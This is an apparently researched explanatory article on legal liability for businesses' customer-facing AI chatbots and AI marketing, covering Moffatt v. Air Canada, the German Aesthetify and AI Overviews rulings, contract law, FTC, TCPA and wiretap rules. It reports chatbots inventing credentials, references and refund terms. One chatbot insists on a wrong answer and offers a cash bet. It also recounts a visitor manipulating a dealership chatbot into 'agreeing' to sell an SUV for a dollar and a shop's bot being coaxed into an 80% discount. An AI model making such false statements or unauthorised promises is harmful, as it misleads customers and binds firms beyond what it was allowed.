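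Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor quoted in CFO Dive, says staff should review AI output as if an intern had prepared it. This is a reasonable standard for how much to check, but AI makes different errors from an intern. An intern who summarises a court judgment has usually read it. The reviewer can also ask the intern where a quotation came from, while a model asked the same question may produce another false reference.

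A firm can't learn from public cases how often reviewers catch errors, because caught errors rarely become news. It can measure its own rate by planting known mistakes in the drafts its staff review and counting how many they find. Staff should know that these tests happen, but not when, and someone has to remove any planted mistakes that reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 70% of the planted mistakes and do as well with real ones, 60 of the 200 wrong answers in the earlier example would still reach customers.

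That example also shows why no team can review everything. Reading 20,000 chats a month at one minute each takes 333 hours, the work of about two full-time employees, and a minute is too short to check a chat against the returns policy. A second model may be an unreliable reviewer if it is the same model as the assistant, as the case of Claudius's chief executive shows. A customer service team could instead have people approve replies that promise money or an exception before they go out, and check only a sample of the rest afterwards.

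## When a firm is held to what its chatbot says

Suppose a shop's assistant tells a customer that she can return opened headphones within 60 days, when the shop's limit is 30. She buys a pair for $200 and tries to return them after 45 days. What the shop owes her depends on three legal questions, which news reports about chatbots tend to treat as one.

| Question | What usually has to be true | What may follow |
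|---|---|---|
| Is the statement the firm's own? | The firm uses the assistant to talk to its customers | The firm answers for the statement as it would for its website, and a court may order it to stop |
| Is the firm liable for the customer's loss? | The firm was careless, and the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost money | Enough money to put her where she would have been without the false statement |
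| Does the firm have to keep the promise? | The assistant's words became part of a contract | The promised refund or price, or its value in money |

The same customer's result can depend on the type of claim she makes. If she would have bought the headphones anyway, the chatbot's wrong answer caused her no loss to claim for. But if the 60 days became part of her contract, the shop has to take the headphones back and refund the $200. In some countries, a consumer association can also get a court order against the shop even when no customer has lost anything.

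### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's date. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied within a week. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not refund the difference.

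Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground, so the tribunal supplied one. Negligent misrepresentation is a false statement made without reasonable care, on which someone reasonably relies to their loss. In Canadian law it has five elements, and the tribunal found all of them:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
- The chatbot's statement was untrue, as the airline's own policy page showed.
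- The airline was negligent, because it had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer, having no reason to think one part of the website was less accurate than another.
- Moffatt lost money as a result, and would not have flown at the last minute knowing that the full fare applied.

Air Canada objected that the correct rule was available elsewhere on its site. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should check one page against another. The airline also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase about a separate entity is the tribunal's reading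 of an argument that the airline left unexplained, though people often attribute it to Air Canada. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website.

The tribunal awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. Moffatt had learned by phone that the reduced fare was about $380 each way. With taxes and charges, two such flights would have cost C$979.48. The tribunal calculated the damages by subtracting this from the C$1,630.36 it said Moffatt had paid. The two ticket prices add up to C$1,640.36, so Moffatt seems to have lost $10 to an arithmetic mistake. The award compensates Moffatt's loss rather than enforcing the chatbot's promise, but the amount is the same either way here, since a customer who knew the real rule could presumably have asked for the reduced fare before flying.

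The ruling is well known but has limited legal weight. The tribunal's decisions do not bind the courts, and Air Canada, represented by an employee, filed little evidence. It relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but did not submit the relevant part. It did not say what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. Nor did it explain how the chatbot worked. A firm that could show how it tests its chatbot and corrects mistakes would be better able to defend itself against a claim of negligence.

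### The Aesthetify judgment

A German court has since examined firms' excuses in much more detail. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify, a company offering minor cosmetic treatments whose managing directors, both doctors, appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It said they were and offered an appointment. It answered two more questions by calling them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist in Germany. Neither director has completed any specialist training.

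When the association complained, Aesthetify switched the chatbot off. It then had an instruction added to answer neutrally about specialists, and a filter to block the word. But it refused to agree to pay a penalty if the claims were repeated, or to pay the association's €260 in costs. On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered it to pay the costs and stop making the claims, or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The law firm Härting explains that the case started in a higher court because German law sends consumer-protection suits of this kind there directly.

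The association relied on Germany's Unfair Competition Act. It had to show that Aesthetify had made a misleading statement in the course of business that could lead consumers to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It did not have to find a patient who had booked because of the chatbot or prove that the company had been careless. Aesthetify raised four main defences.

Aesthetify argued that the answers were not its own conduct, because the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities and no person had decided what it would say. The judges replied that a business can act through software. They cited a 2021 decision by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, about a program that generated contracts from users' answers. The Hamm judges acknowledged that this program assembled passages written by people, but no person approved the individual result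 in either case. They attributed the chatbot's answers to Aesthetify because it had put the chatbot into use and could steer it. The judges took the repair as proof of this control, since an instruction and a filter had been enough to stop the false answers. Leaving a known fault in place would be far harder for a firm to defend than fixing it, even though the fix may create evidence against the firm.

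Aesthetify also said that a vendor, Curia Consulting, had developed, configured and trained the chatbot. This defence failed because the Act makes a business responsible for infringements by those it commissions. Whether Aesthetify can recover its costs from the vendor is a matter between the two companies.

Aesthetify also argued that it could not have foreseen the false answers, because the vendor had used only the company's own website texts and FAQs. Both sides agreed that these had never described the directors as specialists. The judges held that the company did not need to foresee the answers. Foreseeability matters when a business fails to prevent wrongdoing by someone else, such as a seller on its online marketplace, and they did not consider the chatbot to be someone else. They added that Aesthetify would have lost under a foreseeability test too. People considering cosmetic treatment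 obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and the company had advertised the specialist titles of other doctors it employed, so it should have expected the question and realised that the chatbot might invent an answer.

Finally, Aesthetify argued that users know AI makes mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles on the website. The court did not accept that people generally know this. It thought many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and remarked that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it. That remark is hard to answer, but the claim about consumers' trust is the judges' own impression, and a court with survey evidence about how people treat chatbots could disagree.

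The judges left open whether a firm is responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question, because the questions in this case were neutral. They also gave permission to appeal. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final as of June 2026, and the Federal Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled since. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the Moffatt and Aesthetify cases as early signs that judges will treat what a chatbot says like any other content on a website. Both decisions took that approach, but only the Canadian one required a firm to compensate a customer.

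### False statements about other people

A customer-facing assistant can also make false statements about competitors, suppliers or members of the public. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, considered this in a case on May 28, 2026, about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Two related publishing companies complained that a search for their online shop's name and the German word for "scam" produced an overview beginning "Yes". The overview also accused them of luring customers into subscriptions and linked them to unrelated companies. Google's search box had suggested adding the word "scam".

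Google argued that it only displayed other people's information, as a search engine does. The court disagreed, mainly because none of the linked pages connected the publishers with those companies. The overview made that connection in its own words and structure, so it was Google's own statement. Google therefore could not rely on the protections that EU law gives to companies that only host other people's content. The court also rejected the argument that users could check the linked pages. Newspapers are responsible for a false headline even if the article corrects it, and an overview would be of little use if people had to check it against every source.

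This was an interim injunction, and the court refused to ban some of the statements the publishers had objected to. It was also more cautious than the Hamm court about when responsibility begins. The judges thought it arguable that Google has to check an overview only after a complaint, but they did not need to decide, because the publishers had complained twice and Google still had not compared the overview with its sources. A shop would find it harder to ask for such leniency, because its assistant answers questions about things the shop already knows, such as its own returns policy, whereas Google summarises strangers' pages on all kinds of subjects.

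Other German courts have held AI companies responsible. Schebitz (2026), in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*, reports that a court in Aachen also issued an interim injunction, barring false claims in Google's AI Mode about a senior hospital doctor. The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) describes a Hamburg ruling over a false statement by Grok, a chatbot on the social network X, that an association received government funding.

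American courts are at an earlier stage. On July 24, 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to continue a defamation suit against Google, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck says that Google's former chatbot, Bard, spread false accusations of sexual assault. Adams called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided this stage on ordinary precedents. The ruling does not establish that Google is liable. For a sales team, the nearest danger is probably that a customer asks the firm's chatbot to compare its product with a rival's, and the chatbot invents a safety recall of the rival's product.

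### Can a firm blame the machine?

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. The law covers both the vendor that built a refund assistant and the shop that runs it.

Under AB 316, a customer who sues over a wrong answer from the assistant still has to prove her case. The shop can still argue that the answer did not cause her loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. A company in Air Canada's position in California could not blame the chatbot, but it could use its test records to argue that it had been careful.

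In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority published guidance in March 2026 on using AI agents with consumers. Under the guidance, a business is responsible for its agent much as it would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. This is the regulator's view of existing consumer law and does not bind the courts. But the regulator can itself fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking that law, so few firms will want to challenge its view.

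A Chinese court sided with the provider. Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, describes a user named Liang who asked an AI platform about universities for a sibling's college application in June 2025. The chatbot gave the wrong location for a main campus, insisted it was right, and offered 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that the promise did not express any legal intention on the company's part. It also held that the provider was liable for false information only if it had been at fault. The court found that the provider had taken reasonable care, in part by warning users that answers could be wrong.

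The facts behind the Hangzhou ruling were very different from those in the German judgments, with which it seems to conflict. Liang was using a general chatbot to find out about other institutions, and nobody would think that the company had authorised it to bet on its answers. A shop's chatbot that promises a refund is talking to the shop's customer about the shop's goods, and the shop installed it to discuss refunds. The ruling is therefore more useful to a company that makes a general chatbot than to a shop that uses a chatbot for customer service.

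### When a promise becomes a contract

A contract normally needs an offer and an acceptance. Courts decide whether both were made mainly by what a reasonable person would have understood from the words and circumstances, and much less by what either side privately intended. In common-law countries, each side must also give or promise something in return, which lawyers call consideration.

One home warranty dispute comes close to a textbook example of a contract formed by chatbot. In KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*, a customer named Brown says he turned down a warranty company's first proposal, which would have cost him $1,800. His contract allowed a cash payment in place of repair or replacement, so he asked in the chat for "the maximum payout of $3,000.00" and said he would buy and install the new unit himself. The company's AI replied that it would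 "proceed with the payout option of $3,000.00 as per your request". Brown had made an offer, the reply accepted it, and he gave up repair or replacement in exchange. The contract also seemed to provide for that sum, so he had no obvious reason to suspect a mistake.

The company can't escape such a contract just because no employee saw the chat. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, an electronic agent, meaning a program that acts or responds without a person's review, can form a contract with an individual. Federal law is similar, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the firm. Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act recognises contracts between a person and an electronic agent too. Legislators wrote these laws around 2000 with online checkouts in mind, which charge whatever price someone entered. These laws establish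 that software can make a contract, but a court still has to decide whether a chatbot's friendly message was an offer and whether the customer could take it seriously.

#### Apparent authority

If a sales representative may give discounts of only 5% but offers 10% to a customer who can't see that internal limit, the firm usually has to honour the 10%. The representative has apparent authority, which means they can bind the firm because it led others to believe they could. That belief has to be reasonable and has to come from something the firm did, such as giving the person a job title and a desk in the showroom.

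A customer can't see an assistant's system prompt either. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on apparent authority in AI customer service, concludes that a customer could reasonably rely on a chatbot, having no obvious reason to fact-check it. Applying apparent authority is technically difficult because American agency law generally reserves the role of agent for persons and organisations, and treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. This probably matters less than it sounds, because if the program is only an instrument, its words are the firm's own, and the customer can hold the firm to them without that doctrine. Either way, a court would ask what the customer could reasonably believe. For example, a customer could reasonably believe that an assistant on a shop's returns page can approve a $60 refund, but not that it can sell the shop's building.

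Two American cases test how far a firm can be held to what its chatbot says. In one, a business owner is suing OpenAI over confidentiality agreements that ChatGPT helped her write. The Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* reports that she also wants OpenAI bound by a contract that the chatbot tried to sign. She will have to explain what OpenAI did to suggest that ChatGPT could sign contracts for it. In the other, Smith v. Substack, a 2024 federal case, a man sued the publishing platform over assurances from its customer service chatbot. He had complained without success about unflattering posts on a blog it hosted. His claim failed on its facts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can You Sue Over Assurances Made by Company's Customer Service AI Chatbot?* (2024) answers its own title with "maybe", which still seems right.

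#### Obvious mistakes

A customer can't usually hold a firm to an offer they knew, or should have known, was a mistake. In the English case of Hartog v Colin & Shields (1939), sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant per piece. There were about three skins to a pound, so the price was roughly a third of what they intended. The court refused to enforce the contract because the buyer must have realised the price was a mistake.

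Some American courts go further and let a firm out of a deal even when the customer had no reason to suspect a mistake. In Donovan v. RRL Corporation (2001), a newspaper mistakenly advertised a Californian dealer's used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995. The state's supreme court let the dealer cancel because a $12,000 loss over an honest mistake would have been too harsh. Having to honor a mistaken promise of a $60 refund would hardly be harsh enough to meet that standard.

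Judging what the customer knew becomes harder if the customer also uses an AI agent. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), a case about two companies' trading software, Singapore's highest court upheld cryptocurrency trades made at around 250 times the market rate. The court considered what the winning side's programmer knew when writing its software, and found that the programmer had not known of any mistake. That software followed fixed rules, but a language model that haggles with a shop's chatbot has no programmer who set its bids in advance, so a court might have to consider instead what its user knew on seeing the price.

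### Three disputed bargains

No court has ruled on any of the three most quoted chatbot bargains, so the analysis below applies the rules above to the reported facts.

In December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, told its chatbot to agree with everything the customer said and to call every answer a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe SUV for one dollar, and the chatbot agreed. A dollar can be enough consideration for a contract, but no reasonable person would have taken this answer for an offer. The visitor knew that the dealer was not selling a Tahoe for a dollar, because he had dictated the answer himself. Even the Hamm court, which was strict with Aesthetify, left open the possibility of treating provoked answers differently.

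The owner of a small British online shop had a harder problem. After a long conversation, the shop's chatbot gave a customer an 80% discount, which the customer used to place an order worth thousands of pounds. The owner says the chatbot was not supposed to offer discounts. Shops do sometimes cut prices by 80%, so a customer could reasonably believe a banner advertising that discount. A customer who spent an hour coaxing it out of a support chatbot is more like the buyer of the hare skins. Under many online shops' terms, a customer's order is an offer, which the shop accepts only when it confirms the order or dispatches the goods. If this shop had such terms and had not yet accepted the order, the owner could refuse it and return any payment. An automatic email reading "We have accepted your order" would weaken that position.

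The customer of BMW Toronto had the best case. The dealership's assistant, Quinn, made an offer of C$27,162.79, which the dealership revoked and then reinstated after press inquiries. A figure exact to the cent looks calculated, so the customer had no reason to suspect an error unless the figure was far from what the deal was worth. Nothing in the published story suggests a trick. A firm can generally withdraw an offer until it is accepted, so the case also depends on whether the customer accepted before the dealership changed its mind. If not, the customer could still have a claim for negligent misrepresentation, but only for a loss, such as a better deal turned down because of Quinn's figure.

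Bilanz's *Hilfe, falsche Info vom Chatbot! Wer jetzt haftet* (2026) describes a similar dispute in Switzerland. A father asked the chatbot of GoMo, a mobile phone provider, about roaming charges before his daughter went to France. It said her plan included up to three gigabytes. She used much less but got a bill for 44 francs, which GoMo would cancel only if she switched to a plan costing five francs more. Its parent company gave in after a consumer programme on Swiss radio took up the case, and the money was repaid on the grounds that the chatbot had mixed up two pieces of information. Few people would go to court over 44 francs, and a firm that expects to lose has good reason to settle before a judge rules. The small number of rulings is therefore a poor guide to how often customers are in the right.

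### When a disclaimer helps

A disclaimer can protect a firm only if the customer sees it before relying on the chatbot's answer. Two recent rulings against xAI, which makes Grok, show how strict American courts can be about notice. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that a federal judge in California found in August 2026 that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, so xAI couldn't use them to move the case to Texas. Tech Times UK's *Grok Sued for $100 Million Over 9-Step Subscription Cancelation* (2026) reports that in October a California judge refused, for much the same reason, to send a dispute over Grok subscriptions to private arbitration. Both rulings are about where a dispute is heard, but if a link near a chat window isn't enough to hold a customer to the terms on that question, a shop shouldn't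 expect a warning buried in the same terms to excuse a false answer about refunds.

The wording matters as much as the placement. "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help a customer work out which answers to doubt. Moffatt had the same problem, because he had a link to the correct policy but no reason to think he needed it. A more useful notice would be "This assistant cannot approve refunds or change prices. Only a confirmation email from us is binding." This limits the assistant's apparent authority and makes clear what the customer should wait for. In the warranty case, such a notice directly above the message box would have given the company a fair argument that it had not yet agreed to Brown's $3,000.

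Even so, a court may give the notice little weight if the assistant's behaviour contradicts it. If the shop has said that the assistant can't approve refunds, but the assistant then writes "Your refund of $60 is approved", the customer has reason to believe the later and more specific statement. It would be safer to block such sentences using the same limits outside the model that reduce errors.

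Under consumer law, a firm can't use a disclaimer to avoid responsibility for some claims. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, what a trader tells a consumer about a service becomes part of the contract if the consumer takes it into account when deciding to buy. The trader can qualify the statement on the same occasion, so a clear notice in the chat can count, but a clause the customer never saw probably can't. A general warning probably wouldn't have protected Aesthetify. The Hamm court refused to assume that patients discount what a chatbot tells them, and it applied especially strict standards because the subject was health.

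### The case for limiting liability

The best argument for going easier on firms is that even a careful one can't prevent every false answer. Under the Hamm court's approach, each of the 200 wrong answers a month from the busy assistant described earlier could be an infringement if it misleads customers about something that affects their decisions. Härting notes that a business will often learn of the problem only from the faulty answer itself. A small shop may decide the risk is too great and remove its assistant, even though the answers were nearly always right. Its weekend customers will then have to wait until Monday for a reply. Negligence law has traditionally required reasonable care rather than perfection, and the Hangzhou court applied that idea to AI.

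Software can also repeat an error on a scale that people rarely do. A tired employee might misquote the refund policy to one caller, but a chatbot given the wrong policy can promise the same $60 refund to 10,000 customers, which would cost the shop $600,000. A judge might reasonably hesitate to enforce all those promises, especially for customers who would have bought the goods anyway.

These arguments are much weaker for ordinary mistakes. If one in ten of the 200 wrong answers leads to a $60 payment, the shop pays $1,200 a month, far less than having staff read every chat would cost. Firms already bear the cost of their employees' mistakes, and a firm that saves on wages by using an assistant can set aside some of the savings to cover the assistant's errors. The customer can't test the assistant, see its instructions or correct its documents. If she has to bear the loss, the firm has less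 reason to test the assistant or fix its instructions and documents.

A reasonable compromise would treat losses and promises differently. Firms would have to compensate customers who lost money by relying on a believable answer, as Air Canada did, even if the assistant was usually right. Courts would enforce a promise only where the customer had good reason to think the firm meant it. Brown's $3,000 would probably qualify, but the one-dollar Tahoe would not. Existing rules on reliance and mistake already lead to roughly this result, so firms don't obviously need a special exemption for AI. They have a stronger case for a defence of reasonable care when a customer sues for damages, but a firm can use that defence only if it has kept records of how it tested and corrected its assistant.

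## Rules for AI advertising, sales calls and disclosure

Marketing and sales teams work under rules that a firm can break even when nobody loses money, and some of these rules set a penalty for each unlawful call or recording. By contrast, a chatbot's wrong answer about a refund usually costs a firm money only if a customer loses something and complains. Many of the rules are decades older than generative AI. A salesperson who turns on an AI calling agent or meeting note-taker may never have heard of them, because a call centre or agency that knew the law used to do that work.

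### Advertising claims and generated pictures

In the US, an advertiser must have a reasonable basis for every objective claim before the advertisement runs, a duty called substantiation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, derives the duty from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. The advertiser has this duty whether a copywriter, an agency or a language model wrote the words, and the FTC does not have to prove intent to deceive.

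Suppose a marketing assistant asks a chatbot for five emails about a smart thermostat, and one says that it "cuts heating bills by 30%". If the model made up the figure, the firm breaks the law by sending the email. Even a later test showing savings of exactly 30% wouldn't make that email legal. Vague praise such as "the cosiest home on the street" needs no evidence, because nobody could test it. A reviewer therefore only needs to underline each number, comparison and promise in the draft and find the document that supports it.

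An advertisement can mislead through its pictures as well as its words. In FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive (1965), the US Supreme Court considered a television commercial that seemed to show a razor shaving sandpaper clean after shaving cream had softened it. The film-makers had used loose sand on plexiglass. The company said the cream could soften sandpaper given a longer soak, but the court held that the commercial misled viewers into thinking they had seen the proof themselves. An AI-generated "after" photograph in a skin cream advertisement has the same problem, even if the cream works.

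Generated images also raise two copyright problems. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt does not by itself make someone the author of the resulting image, so a competitor may be free to copy a campaign picture that nobody edited. The picture may also infringe someone else's copyright. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of their characters. A firm that publishes such a picture can also be liable, because US copyright infringement does not require intent.

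### Fake reviews and the Rytr order

The FTC's rule on fake reviews, which took effect in October 2024, prohibits a firm from writing, buying or publishing reviews that misrepresent the customer's experience or that come from people who do not exist or have not used the product. It also restricts undisclosed reviews by the firm's own managers and staff. The maximum penalty is more than $50,000 per violation.

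The rule allows people to use AI to write a review. If a customer dictates "came late, works well" and a chatbot turns it into a paragraph without adding anything, the review is honest. A marketing assistant who asks a chatbot for twenty reviews "from happy customers" for the launch page has broken the rule, even if the product is good.

There is more dispute over whether the company that makes the writing tool is also responsible. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing service, of breaking Section 5 with a feature for reviews and testimonials. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the agency said the feature wrote detailed reviews from minimal input, that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them, and that the feature's "likely only use" was to help people post fake reviews. Rytr settled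 that December and accepted a ban on offering any review-writing service.

A year later, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the ban. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls this the agency's first action to carry out the White House's AI Action Plan, which told the agency to reconsider orders that burden AI innovation. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* argues that the original complaint never described a violation. The complaint accused Rytr of giving others the means to deceive. Courts accept that theory in at least three situations: the supplier provides deceptive material itself, the product is inherently deceptive, or the supplier knows or has reason to know that the buyer will break the law with it. The FTC found that none applied. The complaint acknowledged that the tool could draft honest reviews, and did not allege that anyone had published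 a false one. The complaint also called the service unfair, but the FTC now found that it did not show substantial harm to consumers or show that any harm outweighed the benefits.

The original case cited no published review, which is a serious gap because the investigators had Rytr's records and could have searched review sites for matching text. The agency's comparison with other tools is less convincing. Andrew Ferguson, who dissented in 2024 and now chairs the FTC, wrote that the theory would equally condemn the makers of pencils, paper and typewriters, but those tools don't supply the details of a review. A tool that turns two words into a paragraph about a purchase the user never described produces a made-up experience, and it is hard to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to need thousands of them.

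The reversal changes very little for a marketing team, since it protects the company that makes the tool and leaves the rule on fake reviews in place. The FTC also says it will continue to act against firms that use AI to break the law or deceive customers about what their AI can do. It cites DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". A sales team that describes its own product as AI therefore needs evidence for that claim too.

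### AI voices on the telephone

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 prohibits calls to mobile phones that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the prior express consent of the person called. This rule has no exception for business contacts, so purchasing managers' mobile numbers get the same protection as private ones. It covers calls the firm makes, so it does not apply to an assistant that only answers customers' calls.

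In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The ruling makes no exception for technologies that "purport to provide the equivalent of a live agent" (quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke, 2024). A sales call from a conversational AI agent therefore needs the same consent as a call that plays a recorded message.

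Courts no longer have to follow that ruling. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court held that federal trial courts must interpret such statutes for themselves and give the regulator's view only "appropriate respect", according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*. This probably makes little difference to AI voices. The statute covers artificial *or* prerecorded voices, so it applies to a voice that a computer generates during the call, as TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN* (2025) points out.

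A defendant could reply that Congress had in mind machines that play a message to people. The rule on calls to home lines mentions using such a voice "to deliver a message", which arguably doesn't cover a two-way conversation, but the rule on mobile phones doesn't contain those words. One of the few cases about an AI voice does not settle the question. National Law Review reports that in March 2025 a federal court let claims proceed over calls to New Hampshire voters that imitated President Biden's voice, but that the companies seeking dismissal had argued that they did not "initiate" the calls and that political calls to landlines were exempt.

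Appeal courts have since narrowed the law in other ways. In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that the restriction applies only when a call begins with a prerecorded message (Backman and Taub, 2026, *“You Had Me at Hello”–Not at Playback*). A human salesperson who opens the call and then hands it over to an AI agent might escape the restriction there, though needing a person to start each call removes much of the reason to use the agent.

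The type of consent required is also contested. The FCC has required written consent for marketing calls of this kind since a 2012 rule change. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, decided that the statute does not require written consent, according to Inside Global Tech's *Fifth Circuit Effectively Nullifies FCC Prior Express Written Consent Requirement* (2026). Womble Bond Dickinson note that oral consent is enough under that decision. A firm that calls customers across the country should still get written consent, because other courts may disagree and oral consent is harder to prove.

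The rules for text messages are similarly unsettled. Foley & Lardner's *The Seventh Circuit to Issue First Appellate Decision Holding That Text Messages* (2026) reports that people in the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, can't use the law's do-not-call provision to sue over texts. Trial courts elsewhere are split. The Ninth Circuit treats a text as a call under the separate provision on automatic dialling and artificial voices.

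The amounts are large because the statute sets damages for each call. The US Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* lets the person called recover $500 per violation without proving any loss. If a sales team buys a list of mobile numbers and has an AI agent call 10,000 people who never consented, the firm could owe $5 million. A court can triple that to $15 million if the firm broke the law knowingly or willfully. The FCC can also impose fines of more than $23,000 per call, according to Fortune (2024).

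Hardly anyone would sue over one call for $500, but a class action combines the claims. Small errors in the firm's consent records can also be expensive. If the firm made 10,000 calls and 97% of the people had agreed to be called, the other 300 calls would still expose it to $150,000. At ten cents a minute, 10,000 two-minute calls cost only $2,000, so the team would not see the risk by looking at its budget.

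### Recording and analysing conversations

Sales and service teams increasingly use AI to transcribe calls, detect unhappy customers and write up meetings. US federal law generally allows this if one participant agrees, and the firm's own employee can be that participant. The California Invasion of Privacy Act, a 1967 law against telephone tapping, requires everyone's consent. It can apply to a salesperson in another state. In Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney (2006), California's supreme court applied it to brokers in Georgia who recorded calls with Californian clients.

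A participant can't eavesdrop on their own conversation, and a tape recorder isn't considered an eavesdropper. Much of the litigation is therefore about whether an AI vendor is more like a tape recorder or a stranger listening on the line. Courts have used two tests. Under the extension test, the vendor is a tool as long as it uses the conversation only to serve the firm. Under the capability test, the vendor is a third party if it is able to use the conversation for its own purposes, whether or not it does.

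The plaintiffs in Ambriz v. Google sued over software that transcribed their calls to companies such as Verizon and suggested replies to the companies' staff. Google's terms said it would not train its models on a client's data without the client's permission. In February 2025 the judge applied the capability test and let the case continue, because Google could still use the data if a client agreed. Six months later another judge in the same federal district applied the same test in Taylor v. ConverseNow, a case about an AI assistant that takes pizza orders by phone, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025).

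The capability test has some logic. A stranger who listens to a private call without using what they hear has still eavesdropped, and a caller cannot read the contract between a pizza shop and its software supplier. But almost any cloud telephone service could store and study calls, so a strict version of the test would treat ordinary suppliers as eavesdroppers.

In several newer cases the choice of test may not matter, because the vendor allegedly uses the data. Holland & Knight (2026) describe a suit against Invoca, whose software spots phrases and detects sentiment in sales calls. The court adopted the capability test, but the plaintiffs had also alleged that Invoca used the data for itself. Otter, which makes a meeting note-taker, argued that it merely provided a service at the host's direction. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal*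 (2026), the judge let the eavesdropping claim proceed because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them to develop its own models.

| Case | What the AI does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ambriz v. Google | Transcribes calls to customer service | Judge refused to dismiss it in February 2025 |
| Taylor v. ConverseNow | Takes pizza orders by phone | Judge refused to dismiss it in August 2025 |
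| In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation | Transcribes online meetings | Main claims went ahead in August 2026 |
| Thompson v. SoundHound AI | Answers calls to a Chipotle restaurant | Complaint filed in a California state court |
| Chamberlain v. Granola | Transcribes meetings from the user's own computer, with no visible bot | Complaint filed in July 2026 |
| Thele v. Google | Runs Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet | Dismissed in July 2026, after which the plaintiffs amended their complaint |

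A judge who refuses to dismiss a case holds only that the plaintiffs would have a valid claim if their allegations are true, so none of these rulings decides whether a vendor broke the law. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that the judge let federal and California wiretap claims and an Illinois voice-data claim continue, but dismissed the computer-hacking claims with permission to amend them. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) adds that several plaintiffs had not shown that they could reasonably expect privacy in their meetings.

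The complaints suggest which practices attract lawsuits. Bleicher and Landis (2026) explain in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* that the Chipotle customer heard that the call "will be recorded". She argues that she wasn't told an AI company, SoundHound, would receive her words and use them for its own purposes, and she quotes its privacy policy as evidence that it does. Granola notifies the other people in a meeting only if its customer turns the notices on. By default, it allegedly uses anonymised meetings from some plans to improve its models, and a participant without an account can't opt out.

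Google won the first round of the Thele case because the plaintiffs could not name any personal information that Gemini had accessed. They could also have switched the features off. That defence is less useful to a firm that has recorded a customer's voice, because she can point to the recording.

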